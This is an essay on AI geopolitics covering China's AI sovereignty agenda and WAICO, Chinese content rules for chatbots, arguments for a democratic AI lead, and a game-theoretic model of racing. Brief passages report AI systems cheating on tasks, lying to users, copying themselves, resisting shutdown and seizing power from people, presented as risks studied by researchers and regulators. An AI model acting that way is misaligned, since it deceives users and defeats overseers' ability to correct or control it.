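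Dugin and China's rulers both fear for their countries' independence, but they have drawn opposite lessons about foreign ideas. Dugin thinks Russia lost its intellectual independence by borrowing Western science, whereas Chinese schools teach that China lost its political independence, from the Opium War of 1839 onwards, because it had not mastered modern industry and weapons. The Communist Party, whose own doctrine came from Marx, accepts foreign ideas as long as it chooses them. It therefore asks for equal authority over AI rather than a different kind of AI.

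This changes two of the four propositions behind the sovereigntist claim. Chinese policy accepts that a model can reflect its makers' politics, but treats this as a fault that a regulator can correct without anyone first recovering a native philosophy. It also relies on rules agreed between states, rather than on rival powers, to provide restraint.

### From cyber sovereignty to AI

The Chinese government applied this principle to the internet before it applied it to AI. In a 2010 white paper, it stated that the internet within China's territory falls under Chinese sovereignty. At the first World Internet Conference, held in Wuzhen in 2014, the organisers pushed a draft declaration on internet sovereignty under delegates' hotel doors late at night and asked for comments by morning. Some delegates objected, and the conference closed without adopting it.

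In Wuzhen in December 2015, Xi said that the UN Charter's principle of sovereign equality also covers cyberspace. Each country may therefore choose its own path of internet development and its own regulation, and may take part in international governance as an equal. He also said that no country should seek "cyber hegemony" or use the internet to interfere in another's internal affairs. This position, known as cyber sovereignty, is a demand for equality between states, but it also means that no outside standard limits what a government may censor online at home.

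It also challenged the multistakeholder model of running the internet, in which companies, engineers and civil-society groups share decisions with governments. Beijing prefers to leave the decisions to governments, which gives small states such as Togo the same formal standing as the United States but gives none to people outside government, such as Chinese journalists.

In her 2017 paper *A Three-Perspective Theory of Cyber Sovereignty*, Hao Yeli, a retired Chinese major general, explained how state sovereignty could coexist with a global network by dividing cyberspace into three layers. The bottom layer consists of cables and technical standards, where states gain from connecting and can give up some control. The middle layer consists of the applications people use for commerce and daily life, where states have to balance openness against order. The top layer consists of the political system,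 law and ideology, where she allowed no compromise. Her scheme helps explain why the same government can promote open-source AI abroad and police chatbot answers at home.

Xi applied the principle to AI in October 2023, when he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a summit on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Under the initiative, all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. Companies should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they supply with AI, and no state should use AI to manipulate public opinion in another. The initiative also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development, plainly meaning the United States and its partners, though it does not name them.

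In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with the UN remaining the main channel for governance, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). Digital Watch's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that China published an action plan the same day. The plan's thirteen points range from data centres and electricity to shared safety standards, and its guiding principles include respect for national sovereignty. Xi took up the proposed organisation at a leaders' summit later that year. According to Fudan University, this was the first time China's top leader had done so in such a setting.

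### WAICO's members and powers

Representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories, and Caixin Global (2026) adds Brazil, Ethiopia and Venezuela. Vietnam, Iran, Togo and others signed within weeks. By 12 August, China's foreign minister counted 38 founding states, according to Anna Sytnik's Kommersant column *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026). Sytnik, who sits on a Russian expert council on BRICS, notes that no member of the G7 or the European Union has joined.

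BRICS, which Dugin treats as the beginnings of his multipolar order, has also split over joining the AI organisation that China hosts. Seven of its eleven members signed, but India, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia did not. Sytnik thinks India hesitates because it wants to be the one that speaks for the Global South.

The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. Within that limit, the international lawyer Magliveras (2026) finds that its functions are broad. WAICO is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, train people, coordinate national strategies and technical standards, and encourage joint open-source work. A council makes decisions and a secretariat carries them out. Each state has one vote. The council must seek consensus, but if that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting.

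None of these functions would let WAICO inspect a laboratory or forbid a model. A proposal on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, would create a much more powerful treaty body, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as its precedent, that could monitor compliance with safety standards. The agreement that states signed in Shanghai creates something closer to a development agency that also serves as a forum.

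The voting rules are fair, but some members could have more influence over a proposal before the vote. Sytnik points out that the headquarters are in Shanghai and that WAICO has no permanent independent body of scientists to prepare its technical decisions. Members settle disputes by consultation, without binding arbitration. With the council's approval, WAICO can accept money from governments, companies and individuals, but the agreement sets no limit on one donor's share. A small state could therefore have an equal vote on a standard that Chinese officials drafted and Chinese companies paid for. The council could still write rules to prevent this.

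China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reports that China was the first country to do so. Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November. The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. The Russian business site Klerk.ru also gives 26 November as the date of entry into force, but names no third state. China's ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. The Chinese and US governments also agreed in September 2026 to hold a separate dialogue on AI.

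### What a developer in China has to do

China exercises sovereignty over AI at home through administrative rules, chiefly the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other agencies brought into force on 15 August 2023. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a company or university that builds a model without offering it to the public.

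A provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) if its service has "public opinion attributes" or could mobilise people. In practice this covers almost any public chatbot. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing. A company that builds an app on a model that has already been filed goes through a lighter local registration. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked.

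Article 4 of the measures requires providers to uphold the "core socialist values" and lists what their services may not generate. The ban covers content that:

- incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
- endangers national security or damages the national image
- incites separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability
- promotes terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity
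- spreads false and harmful information

Many democracies prohibit some of this, such as incitement to terrorism, but few would let a regulator punish a company because its chatbot damaged the national image.

The core socialist values are twelve terms that the Communist Party adopted in 2012, including democracy, freedom, equality and the rule of law. Most liberals would accept the list. But the terms are too general to show a developer how to train a model, so a national standards committee explained in February 2024 what compliance involves.

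Before using a source of training data, the developer checks a sample and must reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the sample is illegal or harmful. Staff then check at least 4,000 items from the whole collection by hand, and at least 96 per cent must pass. The developer also keeps a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords. The committee lists 31 risks, eight of which come under the heading of core socialist values and largely repeat the bans in Article 4. The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, tests the finished model on at least 1,000 of them, and needs acceptable answers to 90 per cent of those.

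To prevent companies from passing by making their models refuse everything sensitive, the committee requires two sets of at least 500 test questions each. The first contains questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse 95 per cent of them. The second contains questions that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent. The second set must cover China's political system, history, culture and heroes, among other subjects, so a Chinese chatbot has to discuss the Chinese state, and do so acceptably. A national standard based on these requirements took effect in November 2025.

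Putin wants models rooted in traditional values, and Dugin wants a Russian intellect behind them. China has turned the same ambition into a test with a pass mark of 90 per cent, which companies can carry out and inspectors can check. Researchers have tested how far the resulting models censor their answers.

The state has also bargained with its companies. The CAC's draft of April 2023 would have required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model developer could have promised. The final measures require only effective steps to improve accuracy, and they add passages encouraging innovation. The regulator conceded much less on political content.

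Since July 2026 China has also had rules for human-like AI, meaning services that imitate a personality and form an emotional bond with the user. The draft that the CAC published in December 2025 barred providers from designing services to replace human contact or create addiction. Providers had to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and have a person take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide. Minors needed a guardian's consent for emotional companionship. The draft also required training data to be consistent with core socialist values.

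California also has a law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026. It requires operators to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. China's rules are similar, apart from the clause on socialist values. This counts against Dugin's view that only a civilization that has rejected liberalism will defend people against machines of this kind.

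### What official texts say about losing control

Chinese officials have repeatedly written that people might lose control of AI. The 2023 initiative calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. Two weeks after Xi announced it, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, including through problems with controlling them. In September 2024 the national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework that describes a future system acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and trying to take power from people. The second version, published a year later, includes guarding against loss of control among its principles. In Shanghai in 2026 Xi again called for AI to stay under human control, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για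 νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

These texts are much weaker than the rules on content. The initiative and the declaration are political statements, and the framework is guidance with no penalties of its own. Even the requirements of February 2024 mention AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself only in a general passage telling developers to be careful. None of the 31 risks covers such behaviour, and there is no test or pass mark for it. A company can fail its assessment because its model gave the wrong answer about separatism, but no question in the assessment covers whether the model would resist being switched off.

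China probably regulates what AI says more strictly than loss of control for two reasons. The Party sees dissent as a more immediate threat than rogue AI, and regulators can recognise a forbidden sentence, whereas there is no agreed test for loss of control. The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of them. Chinese statements are good evidence that officials know about the danger, but they give Chinese laboratories little reason to slow down.

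### The case from equality

The best argument for China's position is that countries without their own AI may come to depend on foreign suppliers. This argument does not rely on China's own record. A health ministry in Togo that wants AI to read X-rays will probably rent a model from abroad, at a price and on conditions that the owner sets and can change. If its hospitals supply data for the next version, the ministry will still have to pay to use that version. Colonies sold raw cotton and bought back cloth on much the same terms. Since AI may help to produce almost everything else, including better AI, a country that starts as a customer could find it harder every year to become a producer. Xi has this in mind when he warns against creating a "new historical injustice in AI" (State Council of China, 2026).

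The argument then appeals to the common view that those who must live under a rule should have some say in it, a view one can hold without trusting Beijing. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance outside the UN and found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none of them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI cannot be governed by a few countries or companies and that "Every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

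China has also offered practical help. Sytnik observes that the UN gives 193 states a place to agree on principles but does not supply chips, cloud computing or rights to models. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, and 30 countries are to receive a Chinese weather-warning system. Shared among more than a hundred developing countries, the places come to fewer than 50 each. The offer is small compared with the injustice it is supposed to prevent, though it may still be more than Togo's government gets from anyone else.

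The argument establishes that poor countries need access and a voice, but not that governments are the only parties whose consent counts. If all 193 UN member states agreed on a rule, hundreds of millions of people would live under it without ever having had a chance to vote for the government that agreed to it. "Every nation" also leaves out some important places. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but it could hardly join an organisation of states hosted by China, which does not regard it as a state.

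### Does sovereignty shield censorship?

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, an organisation that campaigns for free expression, argues that the language of equality hides what cyber sovereignty means in practice, which is deferring to state control of information. His comments appear in *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views published by CEIAS, a Slovak think tank. He expects WAICO to train officials, set standards and build networks until China's methods look like ordinary good practice, which WAICO's members can then promote elsewhere. He does not expect it to replace other forums.

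Chinese officials reply that every state restricts speech and that none has the right to judge the others. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, and the European Union's rules on AI affect companies around the world that had no vote on them. The officials add that the right to subsistence and development comes first, and that governments that criticize other countries over chatbots have often done little to help those countries get electricity.

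The charge of hypocrisy is sometimes fair. But a German who thinks the law on Holocaust denial is wrong can say so in a newspaper, stand for parliament to change it or challenge it in court. A Chinese user has no comparable way to contest the ban on damaging the national image, and criticising the ban may itself break it. Sovereignty protects a government only from other governments, and China's proposals add no protection for citizens against their own government.

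### Does open AI create a new dependence?

A country that replaces American models with Chinese ones still depends on a foreign supplier. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, expects Chinese norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. She thinks WAICO may serve China mainly by opening channels for its AI and building a group of states that support China at the UN. Sytnik adds that China already writes its national technical requirements into contracts and aid programmes. A government that builds its hospitals' software around those requirements will find it expensive to change later. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, compares the pattern to the Belt and Road and leaves open whether it will lead to pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese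 standards.

China's answer is open-weight models, which a developer cannot withdraw once others have downloaded them. The United States, by contrast, briefly required export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models, according to Blablová. PolicyCN's briefing *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* reports that a Chinese institute draws a similar contrast, with China offering openness and the United States offering export controls and closed blocs. The institute's account is partisan, but open weights do answer Putin's worry about the button, because a downloaded model keeps working even if relations with Beijing collapse.

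They answer it only for the model a country already has. The country still needs chips to run it, engineers who understand it, and a newer model when it falls behind. Chinese developers might not keep releasing new models for free. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, points out in the same CEIAS collection that companies cannot charge much for what anyone can download, and that fierce competition is already squeezing their profits. If investors or the state demand a return, the developers could stop releasing free models, and countries that had built on them would again depend on someone else's decisions.

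Kazakhstan may be the first to find out how much choice a smaller state has. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supply chains for AI and chips, and a month later it became a founding member of WAICO. The WAICO agreement allows members to belong to both, and China loses little by this while it is recruiting. According to Sytnik, the US government has drafted a warning that countries that also join the Chinese system could lose their place in the American one.

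## The case for a lead by democracies

Dugin and the Chinese government both want power over AI spread among several states. Many Americans share their fear that AI could make one political order permanent, but think that somebody will probably build very powerful AI first and that it should be a state whose voters can remove their rulers. British voters removed Winston Churchill in July 1945, less than three months after victory in Europe, and he left office. Chinese citizens cannot vote Xi Jinping out. The argument depends on this difference and doesn't require Americans to be wiser or kinder than anyone else.

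### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the essay on China, he argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, would do the work of billions of scientists and engineers. It could produce a century of progress in military technology in less than ten years, so a country slightly behind would face weapons far more advanced than its own.

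Aschenbrenner's example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet the ground war lasted 100 hours. The American-led coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the lopsided result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, even against a nuclear power. The leading side might find every enemy submarine, sabotage missiles with tiny drones, and build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained.

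The 1991 Gulf War supports Aschenbrenner's argument less than he suggests, because American crews had trained for years on weapons that were already built, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A president who was 95 per cent sure of destroying China's missiles would still be risking a nuclear strike on Los Angeles. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories would shorten the time needed to build new weapons, and that superhuman hacking might give a decisive advantage even sooner. He also admits that nobody knows how much practical obstacles would slow this down. A decisive lead therefore seems possible, but his evidence doesn't show that it is likely.

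He also argued that China could catch up, although many people in the industry had dismissed it as a competitor. By his estimate, its chips cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, which a determined government could afford. China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States had in total. He thought it could steal the key methods, because American laboratories guarded them badly and someone could explain them in a one-hour call.

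He most fears a dictator whom nobody can overthrow. In Leipzig in October 1989, East German security forces did not fire on some 70,000 demonstrators, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Robot police programmed for perfect obedience would have fired if ordered to. AI that checked every citizen for disloyalty might have prevented the march.

Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracies because he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants institutions that can correct their mistakes and let people live differently. Bostrom had much the same worry about a singleton, since a world with one authority has no better-run neighbour to learn from. A Chinese diplomat could agree and still ask why this uncertainty about values doesn't also count against one coalition's complete military dominance. Aschenbrenner can only hope that American pluralism would restrain the winner, and he admits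 that the temptation to crush opposition would be terrible.

### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, turned the preference for democracies into a strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expects AI to cure diseases and reduce poverty more or less by its nature, but sees no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy. If anything, he thinks better propaganda and surveillance will help autocrats. He therefore argues that democracies must make a deliberate effort to win, and suggests they form an "entente", a term from a forthcoming paper by the American research organisation RAND.

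The coalition begins by securing the supply chain for AI. No country can do this alone, because Nvidia designs its chips in California, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and both depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. The members then build larger models and data centres as quickly as they can, while blocking or delaying their adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. If this works, the coalition gains a clear lead, though perhaps only a temporary one.

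They then use the lead to build military forces that no autocracy can match and to offer the benefits of AI to any country that supports their strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accept, the holdouts become more isolated, until even the worst adversaries do better by giving up the contest and accepting the offer too.

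The benefits could be very large. In what Amodei calls a dream scenario, AI helps developing economies grow by 20 per cent a year, and sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's present income per head within five to ten years. But if the benefits include a malaria vaccine, someone has to decide whether to withhold it from a country that refuses the political terms, and Amodei doesn't address this.

Amodei hopes the result will be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand and Fukuyama's dreams come true. Amodei's version, unlike Fukuyama's, starts with a coalition too strong to fight, but he wants persuasion to follow. The coalition would provide information and AI services that autocracies could not block, including something like a pocket adviser for dissidents, modelled on Srđa Popović, who helped to bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. Xi's principle of cyber sovereignty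 is meant to keep such services out.

The date is also an unfortunate choice for foreign readers. Americans associate 1991 with victory in the Cold War, but many Russians remember it as the year their state collapsed, shortly before inflation destroyed their savings. Putin could therefore quote the phrase unchanged in a speech.

Others shared Amodei's view. According to Freethink's *How AI is being drafted for a digital cold war*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in 2024 that those in the lead must choose a strategy that makes the world more democratic. The physicist Max Tegmark observed that the entente strategy was gaining support in national security, AI safety and technology circles in the United States and allied countries.

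### How a lead could buy time for safety

Some people who worry about losing control of AI still want their own side to build it faster, because a country that is far ahead can stop for safety checks without losing its lead. Suppose researchers need six months in the middle of development to check that a new system is safe. A country with a two-year lead could take those six months and still be 18 months ahead. A country with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, so it would be strongly tempted to skip the check. Aschenbrenner makes this point with the same two leads, and researchers have also formally modelled the trade-off between speed and safety.

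He considers the alternative, a treaty, fanciful. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals from the 1980s onwards, each kept thousands of warheads, so a few hundred hidden ones would have changed little. But if a few months' lead in AI is enough for complete dominance, a country that secretly breaks the treaty could win everything. Each side would expect the other to cheat, so it would cheat first. He would rather the democracies win and offer China a deal once it is clear that China has lost. The Chinese government would accept limits on dangerous AI, and in return the democracies would leave it alone and share the peaceful benefits of AI.

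This argument against a treaty and the argument for racing both assume that a short lead is decisive. If it isn't, a country that cheats gains much less, which makes a treaty more practical, and being second is easier to bear. Someone who doubts the Gulf War comparison should therefore doubt both arguments.

A lead also makes nobody safer unless whoever holds it uses it to slow down. Several American companies compete at the frontier, and one that pauses for six months may lose its customers to another. Amodei proposes denying autocracies chips for a few years and using that time to bind all the companies in democracies to common rules. He admits that American policymakers have largely rejected even simple versions of this because there is so much money to make. By September 2026 he was publicly calling for a slower pace.

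### What Amodei added in 2026

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that January, as a sequel to the 2024 essay. The newer essay is much gloomier. Amodei asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world and can take ten actions for every one that anyone else takes. He then considers who might control them.

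The Chinese Communist Party comes first on his list because it combines advanced AI, autocracy and a high-tech surveillance state. But he puts democracies second, followed by undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, including his own. In 2024 he mostly asked how democracies could win, but he now also asks what they might do afterwards.

He makes an important objection to multipolarity. Suppose China, Russia and the United States each have powerful AI and none can defeat the others. The world has avoided a single ruler, but each government can still use its AI to make its own people helpless, as the three superpowers do in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A balance of power would protect the Chinese state from the United States, but it would not protect a Uyghur in Xinjiang from the Chinese state. Defenders of sovereignty have no good reply unless they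 think foreign domination is always worse than domination by one's own government, and many people who have lived under a dictator would disagree.

Amodei wants democracies to stop selling China chips, chip-making tools and data centres, and to supply AI to their own defence and intelligence services. He would let them use it for national defence in any way that would not make them more like their autocratic enemies. He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and urges great caution with autonomous weapons. He also wants an international taboo on the worst abuses, some of which he would treat as crimes against humanity. He goes beyond the universalism of anything Fukuyama asked for in 1989 when he raises the possibility that powerful AI will make autocracy as unworkable as industry made feudalism, leaving democracy as the only acceptable form of government.

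Amodei remains sceptical about international agreements, apart from a possible one on biological weapons. He writes that if all the companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. A reader of *The Adolescence of Technology* reasonably asked on the forum LessWrong how anyone knows this, since no coalition has seriously tried to negotiate a slowdown. Amodei argues that nobody could enforce one, but his own plan depends on governments being able to track and withhold the chips that powerful AI needs. Enforcing a treaty would mostly require the same controls.

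### Dominance as American policy

The US government adopted a related strategy in July 2025, though it sought a lead for America more than for democracy. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". His advisers compare the contest to the space race and argue that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards.

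They propose to win by removing regulations, building data centres and power stations, and exporting American AI. They also propose research on controlling AI and tests for national security risks. Like Amodei, they want to secure a lead first, but they treat rules on companies mainly as obstacles, whereas he wants to use the lead to make room for such rules.

The administration's language about values also resembles Putin's complaints about Western models. The plan calls for models free of ideological bias and, in the same chapter, for leading open models "founded on American values". It asks a federal standards institute to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. It also accuses international bodies of promoting "cultural agendas" that clash with American values.

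In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who co-wrote the plan, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies, and argued instead for the independence and sovereignty of nations. The United States and China now both defend sovereignty in AI, but China wants states to write common rules, while the United States would rather supply the technology.

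Trump ordered an export programme on the day the plan appeared. The order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), is meant to get other countries to adopt American technology, standards and governance models. The "stack" is everything a customer needs, from chips and data to models, security and finished applications. The International Trade Administration (2025), part of the Commerce Department, asked for public comments in October 2025 and took proposals from groups of companies between April and June 2026. It received 78 applications and was reviewing them in July, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

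The International Trade Administration's *Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* describes one kind of package that, once approved, American officials will present to foreign buyers as a standing offer. Approved packages may also get priority in export licensing and referrals to the Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, according to the law firm Pillsbury. William Kimmitt, the official in charge, hopes this will help the next generation of global AI infrastructure run on "American technology, standards, and values", the Department of Commerce reported.

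The plan offers this technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" and doesn't require them to be democracies. Trump had already announced large AI deals with Gulf monarchies. Aschenbrenner had warned against building data centres in "dictatorships that offer easy money", and Amodei warns that such a government could seize the centres and use the AI inside them. A coalition of democracies would have to refuse some very rich customers that an American alliance could accept.

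The administration has also changed its mind about what to sell to China. President Biden had tried to control access to advanced chips worldwide. Trump withdrew Biden's last set of rules, then reversed his own restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip, and in December 2025 agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200. Supporters of such sales say America wins when the world runs on its technology. Amodei compares their position to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. He is surely right that America can't pursue a strategy of denying China chips while selling them to it, although how much the controls achieve is a separate dispute.

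### Karp and national purpose

Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska make a philosophical case for the American version in *The Technological Republic*, the 2025 book that Dugin's AI system adapted for Russia. They recall that Silicon Valley grew through military contracts and government research, and complain that its best engineers later turned to advertising, shopping and photo-sharing apps. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company did not renew the contract. Karp and Zamiska think these engineers owed something to the country that had made their careers possible. They want a new alliance between the state and the software industry to build AI weapons before America's enemies do.

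They also argue that people won't make sacrifices for procedures and tolerance alone. In their view, a nation needs a shared culture and the confidence to say what it stands for, and they believe educated Americans have become afraid to say it. They admire how Lee Kuan Yew built a national identity in Singapore, though Fukuyama used Singapore as an example of capitalism without liberal democracy.

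Karp and Zamiska have a point about motivation. Someone who believes only in universal values may struggle to explain why she should build missiles for one country, and a democracy that nobody will defend won't lead for long. Karp's company, Palantir, stands to profit from the duty they describe, but that doesn't make them wrong.

The problem with Karp and Zamiska's appeal to national purpose is that it gives a Chinese engineer the same reason to build AI weapons for China as it gives an American engineer to build them for America. It also mainly explains why an American lead would be better for Americans, whereas Aschenbrenner and Amodei can tell a Brazilian why it would be better for Brazil than a Chinese lead, because they appeal to freedoms that Brazilians also want.

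### Is this just hegemony?

The United States government calls its goal in AI dominance, which supports the claim by Russian and Chinese officials that it seeks hegemony. A defender of a lead by democracies can admit this and point to how dominant powers have behaved. The United States did not invade France when it expelled American troops in 1966, whereas the Soviet Union sent tanks to stop Hungary from leaving the Warsaw Pact in 1956. The United States also had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not use them to conquer anyone.

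This is a good reply for allies, but a weaker one for other countries. The United States helped overthrow elected leaders in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, and it invaded Iraq in 2003. Even allies have become nervous. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary on the Action Plan by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Vivek Chilukuri writes that foreign governments fear Washington will use their dependence on its technology against them, as it has done in trade. He recommends partnerships that protect their sovereignty. But his colleague Janet Egan considers it an advantage that complete packages of American technology would give countries less reason to build sovereign AI.

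A deeper problem with the deal Aschenbrenner would offer China is that the United States would by then be strong enough to break its promise to leave China's government alone, and would face no consequences for doing so. Chinese leaders would also have read Amodei, who wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". They would have to trust future American presidents to keep Aschenbrenner's promise rather than follow Amodei's plan. If they didn't, they would have good reason to keep competing.

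### Would the winners stay democratic?

The case for a lead by democracies assumes that voters could still remove leaders who had very powerful AI. Elections work partly because soldiers, police and civil servants might refuse to help a president who ignored the result. AI could do much of their work, so a small group might no longer need their cooperation. Amodei fears that there will be too few "fingers on the button" when AI is used this way, and other researchers have studied how AI might help someone carry out a coup.

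He compares AI in democratic hands to an immune system, which the body needs but which can attack it. American law has gaps that AI would widen. He thinks the government could probably record every public conversation in the country without violating the Constitution. Until recently nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and sort citizens by loyalty. He therefore supports new civil liberties laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

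A dispute in February 2026 showed how little of this protection exists. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. A supplier's contract is a weak way to limit a democracy's army, because the army can find another supplier.

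Defenders of a democratic lead can still argue that a country with courts, newspapers and opposition parties has a better chance of limiting its rulers than one without them. That seems right to me when comparing democracies with China today, but it only supports a lead by countries that keep those institutions working. The limits on rulers therefore have to be in place before AI gives them more power. Amodei himself says some democracies' safeguards are already eroding.

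### Would rivals hurry?

*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that if American leaders announce that losing the race means permanent subjection, Chinese leaders may conclude the same about their own country. The essay argues that Aschenbrenner helps to create the dangerous world he claims only to describe, because governments that treat AI as a matter of national survival turn to military force and stop thinking about what threatens humanity as a whole.

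Aschenbrenner would reply that China will not need an essay to see what AI means for its government's power. He expects the government to notice as AI companies grow enormous and their systems begin to replace programmers, so a democracy that had kept quiet would only have lost time. He is probably right that silence wouldn't hide the technology. But governments also respond to each other's intentions, and Beijing would interpret an American offer of joint limits differently from a promise of unchallenged dominance.

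The danger is greatest when the strategy is close to succeeding. Aschenbrenner wants to offer China a deal once it becomes clear that the United States will win. But a Chinese government that believed this, and didn't trust the deal, might conclude that it had only a few months left to attack American data centres or seize Taiwan's chip factories. Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives to strike first to be tremendous, at least initially.

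## The case that the race itself is the danger

Whoever wins the race to build a superintelligent machine will still have to control it. If they cannot, it hardly matters whether they work in California or Hangzhou, and Dugin, Xi and Amodei are arguing over an advantage that none of them would keep. Some researchers therefore regard the race as a greater danger than any country in it. Someone can hold this view and still much prefer democracy to dictatorship.

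The worry about control comes from how developers make these systems. Instead of writing a model's behaviour line by line, engineers run an automatic training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. Nobody understands these numbers well enough to tell what goals the model has or to give it a chosen goal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that current models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie to users although their developers try to stop them. A far more capable system with slightly wrong goals could do much more harm, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money and computing power, and without being switched off.

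Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of the AI researchers who answered saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. No government would license a nuclear power station at that level of risk, though most of the researchers thought the chance was smaller.

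### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to show how competition could make a disaster more likely. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

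A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. To overtake, the trailing team must cut its own safety to just below s − D. It then wins, and its AI succeeds with a probability of about s − D. If it stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the trailing team. It therefore cuts corners when

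s − D > s(1 − e)

This simplifies to s > D/e. If the leader's safety exceeds D/e, the other team will overtake it, so the leader's safety can be at most D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result.

If the leader has a lead of 0.2 and the enmity between teams (how much they dislike each other's victory) is 1, the leader's safety level is only 0.2, which means a four-in-five chance of disaster. Safety rises to 0.5 when enmity is 0.4, and to 1 when enmity is 0.2, which removes the danger. Only the enmity differs between these cases, since the technology and the lead are the same.

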